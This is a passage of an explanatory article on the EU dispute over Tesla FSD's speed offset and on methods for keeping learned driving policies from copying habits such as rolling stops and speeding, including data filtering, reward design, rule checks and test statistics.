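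Sweden's Transport Administration objected first, writing in a letter dated 30 April that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). It wanted EU countries to vote against FSD unless Tesla removed the system's ability to speed.

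The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, says in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that Tesla's speed offset violates paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 of UN Regulation 171. Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* explains that this paragraph forbids a system from letting the driver set a default offset that takes the maximum speed above the limit. ETSC also said that Tesla had never requested an exemption for the offset. Tesla's own summary supports this, since it lists five exemption requests, including one for contextual speed but none for an offset chosen by the driver.

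ETSC accepts that road layout and markings, but not the speed of other cars, can help a car work out the limit. Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* (2026) reported the group's complaint that Contextual Max Speed lets a car use other drivers' violations to justify its own. This concerned ETSC more than the regulation's wording did. The group warned that approval would give every manufacturer a model for ignoring speed limits.

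Tesla mainly defends the offset by saying that the human driver remains in control, according to InsideEVs. Officials in Estonia and Denmark also pointed to the driver's responsibility. But Traficom noted that speeding is very common in Finland and may become just as common with FSD. Regardless of who is fined, a regulator has to consider how many people will use the function and how fast they will drive.

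Tesla also had a practical reason for the offset. If the software reads a speed limit as lower than it is, the driver needs a way to make the car go faster. But the driver can press the accelerator, and a 50 percent margin on every road is a crude remedy for an occasional misreading.

### The 10 percent compromise

On 6 October, German transport minister Steffen Bilger announced that Tesla had agreed to limit the offset to 10 percent, and promised to support rapid approval across Europe. RDW approved the change on 3 November, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). The offset now returns to zero every time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default. Tesla also renamed the system in Europe from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving.

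Later that month RDW approved a further update. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that the update requires the driver to confirm any maximum speed above the displayed limit by scrolling a control wheel, and makes the speed sign on the screen pulse red while the car is speeding.

These changes make speeding a more deliberate choice. The reset may also help with the UN rule, since an offset that disappears after each trip is arguably not a "default" one. But a car with a 10 percent offset can still break the speed limit, and the extra speed matters when it has to stop. With the same reaction time and braking, a car that starts at 55 km/h is still doing about 27 km/h where one that starts at 50 has stopped. A car that starts at 75, the old maximum, is still doing about 65 at that point.

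The cap also depends on the car having the correct speed limit. If it uses a limit of 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, as it often did in the Belgian tests, a 10 percent offset allows 55 km/h, 83 percent over the real limit. According to Auto.cz, the Belgian testers used neither Speed Offset nor Contextual Max Speed, so removing both functions wouldn't have prevented the speeding they recorded.

Mannes reported in *Un groupe de sécurité exhorte l'UE à rejeter le système FSD* that Musk said delaying approval "will cost lives". Tesla reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It cautions that these comparisons don't control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and that drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions. Even if FSD accounts for the entire difference, the figures cover the whole system, so they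 don't show that it needs to speed to be safe. Regulators could approve FSD without the speed offset.

By early December, twelve EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval, but the EU had not voted on it. The committee of national experts had discussed the system in June and October, and the European Commission moved its next meeting from 1 to 15 December, according to *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026). The draft agenda for the 15th included a "possible vote" for the first time. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany had promised its support, while France said it wouldn't authorise the system as it stood, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*.

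The 10 percent cap hadn't ended the negotiations. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reported on 2 December that the Commission was drafting a decision but had written that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary. If the countries reject the system, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months.

### Who should decide?

The vote matters to other manufacturers because, if the Commission authorises Tesla's exemption, it must start adapting the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could do what the exemption allows Tesla to do. ETSC's letter *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* argues that the vote is therefore a major policy decision, yet the committee meets in private and outsiders have no formal chance to question the evidence.

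That is a good criticism, but the European process was more open than Tesla's decision to allow rolling stops. National authorities examined the speed offset, several published their objections, and Tesla had to change the offset. In 2020, Tesla decided by itself that 5.6 mph was slow enough to pass a stop sign, and most pedestrians had no way of knowing.

Traffic rules can be mistaken, and legislatures do change them. In 1982, Idaho began letting cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs, and several other states later passed similar laws. Tesla could make the same case for automated cars. It already had a list of conditions for a safe roll, and it could give state legislatures its data on speeds, near-misses and missed pedestrians. If only some intersections have needless stop signs, a town can replace those signs with yield signs, which would help every driver there.

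A car that has to get around a fallen tree can't wait for the law to change, but public bodies can write exceptions for emergencies and obstructions in advance. No emergency requires a car to roll through an empty intersection or join a line of speeding drivers, so a company that wants exceptions for either has time to ask for them. Changing the law openly would also tell everyone else what to expect, including a parent who is teaching a child to cross at an all-way stop and needs to know whether cars are supposed to stop.

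## How can bad habits be kept out of a learned driving policy?

Developers can first try to keep out bad habits by choosing which recordings to train on. Later, they can change what the training rewards, check the network's plans against written rules, and test the finished car. These methods fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use more than one.

### Choosing the recordings

The simplest approach is to learn only from good drivers. Aurora, which builds self-driving trucks, says in *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) that it does this by learning from recordings of experts, and that people who are well trained, focused and attentive are generally quite good drivers.

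A carmaker with recordings from millions of customers has to decide which drivers are good enough to imitate. Hard braking and tailgating are easy to measure, but a driver can roll gently through a stop sign without doing either, so some of the smoothest drivers may do this habitually. Drivers differ greatly in how often they skip stops, so choosing them carefully would help, but the company would have to check how they behave at stop signs.

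The developer can also choose training clips individually. A car records its own speed, so software can easily check whether it stopped. It is harder to establish whether there was a stop sign, where the line was, and whether a police officer was waving traffic through.

Small filtering errors matter because full stops are so rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 clips show full stops, which is Tesla's rate, and a filter sorts both kinds of clip correctly 99 percent of the time. It keeps about 5 full stops and 10 rolls. Two-thirds of the clips it keeps then show a violation, so a network trained on them that takes the most likely action still rolls. To get rolls down to 1 percent of the clips it keeps, the filter could let through only about 1 roll in 20,000. If 24 percent of drivers stopped fully, as in Connecticut, only about 3 percent of the clips kept by the original filter would show rolls.

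### Who decides what counts as a violation?

Filtering out speeding requires an accurate speed limit for each road. In the Belgian tests, the Tesla's screen showed the wrong limit on about 90 percent of the 30 km/h stretches. If Tesla filtered its clips using the same reading, it would keep recordings of people driving at 50 km/h there as examples of lawful driving. Sudhakar and colleagues, whose RedLight-VLA network learned from automatic labels, warn that such labels repeat the errors of the perception software that produces them.

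Deciding whether a clip shows proper yielding often requires human judgment, for example about whether a pedestrian at the curb means to cross. The people labeling the clips need instructions based on the traffic law of each state or country. Tesla's labelers were told to look for driving like that of a five-star Uber driver, which is a different standard from traffic law. A company could have two people label each clip independently and count their disagreements, but it would still be judging its own training data.

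Strict filtering also throws away useful driving. If engineers delete every clip in which someone crosses a double yellow line, the network loses its examples of getting around a fallen tree. If they delete every rolling stop, the remaining clips come disproportionately from busy intersections, where drivers had to wait for others. Acerbo and colleagues, for example, removed every lane change from their highway recordings, along with every moment when there was no car ahead, so their planner could only learn to follow another car in its lane.

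Engineers can cut out the few seconds around a violation instead of discarding the whole clip, or they can keep the clip for training a simulator. They can also mark sensible exceptions, such as the detour around the tree, so the filter leaves them in.

### Adding lawful examples

A company can pay people to make full stops instead of searching for them in recorded clips. If a hired driver passes 30 stop signs an hour and stops at each one, 5,000 full stops take about 167 hours. At Tesla's rate, the company would have to search a million stop-sign clips to find that many. Hired drivers can also stop at empty intersections, where customers seldom do.

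The network may instead learn something else that the hired drivers' clips have in common. If the drivers all work in Phoenix, it may learn to stop fully only in places that look like Phoenix.

Extra examples should help most with rules that rarely apply, such as the ban on overtaking in Belgium's cycle streets. Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* explains why. If a situation has probability *p*, a network trains on it only about *pT* times in *T* training steps, and the other steps add noise that can drown out what it learned. The difficulty is real, although Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, competes with companies that rely on data alone.

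A driving policy can also learn bad habits from a computer program. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate a rule-based program in a driving simulator. After this training, the network kept to a safe speed on icy roads in only 43.6 percent of cases. The researchers attributed this to demonstrations that didn't always comply with the traffic rules. The program reacted to red lights and obstacles, but its designers had probably not made it slow down enough for ice.

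### Making the network report what it sees

A network trained on lawful clips can still learn the wrong cue for stopping. At a red light, the brake lights of the car ahead may predict the driver's braking about as well as the signal does. In RedLight-VLA, published in August 2026, Sudhakar and colleagues tried to keep their network from relying on such cues by training it to report the signal as well as plan a path.

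The network turns camera images, the car's recent motion and the route into a sequence of tokens, the units of data that a language model processes. The team added three blank tokens to this sequence, one for the traffic light and two for the stop line. The model fills these tokens with information as it processes the scene. Small additional networks then use them to predict whether a relevant light is present and what color it is, and whether there is a stop line and, if so, its distance and angle. Wrong predictions add to the training error. The part that plans the path works from the same processed sequence, so it can use this information too.

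The network learned to match the car's existing perception software about 95 percent of the time on whether a light was present, and about 94 percent of the time on its color. But the share of planned paths that crossed the line on red fell by only half a percentage point, and the team gave no margin of error. Giving braking examples extra weight did not reduce that share further, though it brought the car's planned speed at the line closer to the driver's.

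Sudhakar and colleagues caution that a correct report doesn't prove the network uses that information when it plans. They also tested only the paths it planned on recorded scenes and didn't let it drive.

This method works better for perception failures than for copied habits, because a network can detect every stop sign and still roll past them, as the drivers it learned from did.

### Penalizing crashes

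Reinforcement learning lets engineers reward something other than similarity to the driver. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two at Waymo, using more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco. In simplified notation, training looks for the policy *π* that maximizes:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

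The first part is the total reward *R* that the policy earns while driving in simulation, where *γ* makes later rewards count slightly less. The second part is larger when the policy gives a high probability to the action *a* that the human took in situation *s*. The number *λ* sets how much imitation counts.

The researchers compared this with two kinds of imitation and with reinforcement learning alone. A failure was a ten-second scenario in which the car collided or left the road. These are the results when all four methods trained on the hardest tenth of the data:

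| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenarios | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenarios, the combination had 38 percent fewer failures than the better form of imitation. Across all scenarios, it did slightly worse than that form and covered less distance. The other road users in the simulation repeated their recorded movements, so some drove into the policy's car when it was not where the human driver had been.

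The rewards covered only collisions and leaving the road, with the car losing points for coming within a metre of another vehicle or getting too close to the edge of the road. At an empty intersection, it would lose no points whether it stopped, rolled through or drove straight through at 30 mph. Imitation alone would determine what it did, so a network trained on typical drivers would roll through.

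Lu and colleagues did not explicitly reward their policy for obeying traffic rules, and they acknowledge that this caused a small number of failures. They examined 40 failures from each of two methods. The combined method had seven crashes in which the car strayed into another lane or merged badly, while imitation in simulation had none. They suggest adding traffic rules to the reward in future work.

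They also found that a small reward for progress got the car further along its route without much loss of safety. But at a stop sign, rewarding progress without penalizing rolling would make the habit worse, because stopping takes time.

### Penalizing violations

Newer work does put traffic rules in the reward. Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-R1*, found speeding in more than 10 percent of the training scenes in nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving. They first trained a network to predict human driving, then adjusted it with a score of roughly this form:

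$$R = (\text{no collision}) \times (\text{on the road}) \times (w_1\,\text{comfort} + w_2\,\text{speed limit} + w_3\,\text{progress})$$

The first two terms are 1 if the car passes and 0 if it fails, so a crash reduces the whole score to zero. Speeding only lowers one part of the sum, and faster progress can make up for it if *w*₃ is large enough. Engineers who choose the weights are therefore deciding how much progress makes up for speeding, whether or not they realize it.

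Tang and colleagues report that this training made the planner safer. They also had to fix a standard training method, which compares several attempts at the same scene and divides the differences in score by their spread. Suppose that in one scene half the attempts score 0.92 and half score 0.90 because the ride is slightly rougher, while in another half score 0.9 and half crash and score 0. Dividing by the spread gives the two differences equal weight. Nearly 80 percent of the scenes involved no safety violation, so comfort dominated the training. Dividing by the same constant in every scene instead makes the difference between crashing and not crashing count 45 times as much as the difference in comfort.

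That priority is sensible, but it doesn't help with violations that look harmless. Speeding without a crash still changes the score only slightly, so engineers who care about speeding have to give it a large weight.

The method also penalizes the network for moving too far from human driving. This keeps the car from behaving strangely, but it protects bad habits as well. If *β* is the strength of that penalty, and the network has a single choice to make, the ideal result of training is:

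$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{human}}(a)\, e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

If people stop fully 0.5 percent of the time, a full stop has to score about 9.9*β* more than a roll for the network to stop fully 99 percent of the time. The factor 9.9 is the natural logarithm of 19,701, the weight that full-stop clips needed to make up 99 percent of the training data. In principle, a modest reward can therefore overcome a very common habit.

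Training can reward a full stop only after the network makes one. If it stops once in 200 attempts and makes four attempts at each scene, only about 2 percent of scenes will include a full stop. Engineers can help by giving partial credit for slowing down, as long as a crawl always scores lower than a full stop.

Dagda and colleagues rewarded obedience more directly. They turned parts of the UK Highway Code into three checks for safe speed, following distance, and yielding to pedestrians and cyclists. Each check that applied in a scene scored +1 if the car passed it and −1 if it failed. The network's reward was the average of these scores, plus a small bonus, minus the squared difference between its action and the demonstrator's.

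The best version raised the overall pass rate from 92.9 to 97.6 percent. It kept to a safe speed in every icy scene and yielded in every scene that required it, which the network had never done after imitation alone. Following distance barely improved. Although the network obeyed the rules more often, it also matched the demonstrator's steering and throttle more closely than before.

These results come from about 3,600 simulated images, and the network's actions didn't affect what happened next. The researchers used the same checks to train and grade the network. A separate AI model described each scene to the checker, and if it missed a pedestrian, the car could ignore that pedestrian and still pass. The check for yielding only required the car to begin slowing down. The reward didn't include completing the trip, and the best version braked more often than the other two trained with reinforcement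 learning. The system had no stop-sign rule, although one would fit into it.

### Common and incorrect, rare and correct

A penalty makes lawful driving more likely, but it doesn't stop the network from occasionally planning something unlawful. A separate check can reject such a plan before the car follows it. Mobileye and Aurora both argue that a learned policy needs such checks.

In the slides *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, write that end-to-end training optimizes for the path a human would most probably take, an objective that "prefers 'common & incorrect' over 'rare & correct'". Their first example is the stop sign, where drivers commonly make an incorrect rolling stop and rarely the correct full stop. Their other examples are reckless drivers and rude drivers who cut in line.

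The stop-sign example is right for a network that takes the most likely action, but the other two are weaker. Most drivers don't cut in line or drive recklessly, so such a network usually wouldn't copy those who do.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue that end-to-end developers have moved hand-written code offline rather than eliminated it. Tesla's special training for stop signs supports this argument, since people at Tesla had to impose the rule through the data.

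### Mobileye's safety rules

Mobileye's answer is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which it published in 2017. Mobileye's *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts* describes RSS as a mathematical version of common-sense ideas such as "dangerous situation" and "proper response", and claims that the company's system is guaranteed to comply with these definitions.

CTech's *Mobileye's Mathematical Approach is the Key to the Autonomous Vehicle Revolution* introduces the five rules of RSS through an interview with the technology chief. The car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way when another driver fails to yield. It must be careful where its view is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

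The first rule assumes the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The following car needs at least this distance:

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* in that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *B*. If both cars travel at 50 km/h, *ρ* is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 23 metres. If engineers assume a *B* of 6 instead, the distance falls to about 19 metres. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumptions being right and on the sensors measuring the distance and speeds correctly.

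None of the five rules requires a full stop at a stop sign. A slow roll through an empty intersection with a clear view would probably satisfy all of them. RSS mainly separates safe driving from dangerous driving, although the slides describe it as the part that "separates correct from incorrect". Mobileye would need an additional rule from traffic law to prevent the rolling stop in its own example, and it may well have one.

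### Aurora's invariants

Aurora encodes hard traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, directly in its software as invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, predicts that developers of pure end-to-end systems will end up patching code onto the output, for example to make the car stop at stop signs instead of rolling through them as people do.

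According to Bagnell, the truck's software proposes many possible paths, ranks them and follows the best one, repeating this many times a second. Engineers can leave out proposals that break simple constraints and enforce more complex constraints in the ranking. For everything else, the software learns from expert drivers to score paths so that the experts' choices are the most probable. Annotators fill in rare situations that the experts never met. So if nobody writes a constraint requiring complete stops, the truck will tend to stop the way its expert drivers did.

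An invariant for stop signs could be quite short. Once the car is within 5 metres of the stop line, the software would reject any path that crosses it until the wheel sensors have read zero speed. The software would also have to record that the car had stopped, or the car could never leave.

Bagnell points out that engineers can write a rule like "don't depart the roadway" only if the system has a meaningful notion of a roadway. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims that the company's main model keeps an explicit record of objects and road features alongside what it has learned, so that the company can check the car's plans as it drives. According to Elluswamy, Tesla's network can also report traffic signs, so Tesla may already have what it needs to write a stop-sign check.

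If the software misses the sign, the rule never applies. Neither Urmson nor Bagnell gives figures for how often Aurora's trucks break traffic law, so their posts explain a sensible design but don't show how well it works.

### When rules conflict

A car with many rules needs a way to choose between them. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues, then at the self-driving company nuTonomy, proposed a "rulebook", a set of rules and a ranking. Each possible path gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule. With a complete ranking, the car compares two paths on the most important rule first and moves to the next only if they tie.

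Suppose the rules, in order of priority, are to avoid collisions, stop fully at stop signs, stay in the lane and save time. At an empty intersection, stopping and rolling through are equally good at avoiding collisions, so the car stops because of the second rule. It stops no matter how much time rolling would save, whereas under a weighted sum a large enough time saving could outweigh the stop-sign rule.

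The same ranking leaves the car stuck behind a broken-down truck, because staying in the lane ranks above saving time. Engineers could add a rule against blocking the road for more than a minute and rank it above staying in the lane. The car could then pass the truck if it could do so without risking a collision. A regulator could read the ranking and object to it. Censi and colleagues also let engineers leave some rules unranked relative to each other, and let different regions have different rulebooks.

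Ranking works badly when differences are tiny or uncertain. Leaving a stop nearly always carries slightly more collision risk than staying put, so a car that always minimized that risk first would never move. Engineers have to decide how small a risk counts as zero, which brings back some of the judgment the ranking was supposed to replace.

Written priorities can also be wrong. One led some of Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses, but Waymo could identify and change it.

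### What to measure

A developer who has used all these methods still has to check whether the car stops, because similarity to human driving doesn't measure this. In the RedLight-VLA study, the network's paths came about 10 percent closer to the driver's both at traffic lights and away from them, so the improvement can't be used to judge whether the network obeyed the lights.

General safety measures can also miss rolling stops. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) describes the average time between failures as a key benchmark for self-driving, usually applied to accidents or harm. By that standard, a car could repeatedly roll through stop signs at empty intersections without a failure.

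A score that combines compliance with different traffic rules can hide a bad habit. The network that Dagda and colleagues trained by imitation passed 92.9 percent of all checks but failed every check on yielding. Developers should report full stops, speeding and yielding separately, and count how often each rule applied.

For stop signs, tests should record the car's lowest speed, where it reached that speed and how long it stood still. For speeding, they need the legal limit from a source other than the car. They should also count unnecessary stops and long waits, because a car that never moves would commit no stop-sign violations. RedLight-VLA planned more stops at green lights as it ran fewer red ones.

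A driver supervising the car can hide its failures. If the driver brakes just before the car would have rolled through a stop sign, the recording shows a full stop. Testers should count these stops separately from those the car makes on its own.

Simulation avoids that problem and puts nobody at risk, but the simulated drivers have habits too. *RLFTSim* (2026) shows examples in which a traffic model produced right-of-way violations and collisions with pedestrians until further training corrected it. Simulated traffic that always obeys the law would make the test too easy, since a real car has to cope with people who don't stop.

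### How many stops are enough?

Suppose a car makes *n* stops without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the stops are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A test of 3,000 stops without a roll supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But a car whose true rate is 1 in 10,000 still has about a one-in-four chance of failing the test by rolling through at least one stop.

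The bound holds only if the stops are reasonably independent. If testers drive past the same 30 signs 100 times each, a car that handles one sign badly will probably do so every time. With a correlation of 0.1 between stops at the same sign, the 3,000 stops give only as much information as about 275 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 90. Testers would learn more from 3,000 different signs.

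A car may also stop properly in the Chill profile but roll through stop signs in Mad Max, and its behavior may differ between California and Belgium, so each combination of profile and region needs its own test. Five profiles and ten regions make 50 combinations, which would require 150,000 stops at 3,000 each. If Tesla sent an update to 1 percent of its 1.7 million FSD customers, and each car came to one stop sign a day, it would record that many stops in about nine days, assuming the cars were spread evenly across the combinations. But test drivers should try the update first, because a bad one would put the early customers and everyone around them at risk.

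Developers need to repeat the test for each update because retraining can bring an old habit back. If the old version rolled through 1 percent of stops and the new one rolls through 2 percent, they need about 2,300 stops with each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. They also shouldn't keep retesting the same version until it passes. A car with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing a single test, but about an even chance of passing at least one of 14.

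When a car fails, the developer has to find out why. Aurora's *AI Transparency* says that after a truck mishandles a traffic light, engineers check whether the truck missed the signal, misread its color, wrongly predicted what another driver would do, or interpreted the scene correctly but made a bad decision. Only a bad decision after a correct interpretation would suggest a copied habit.
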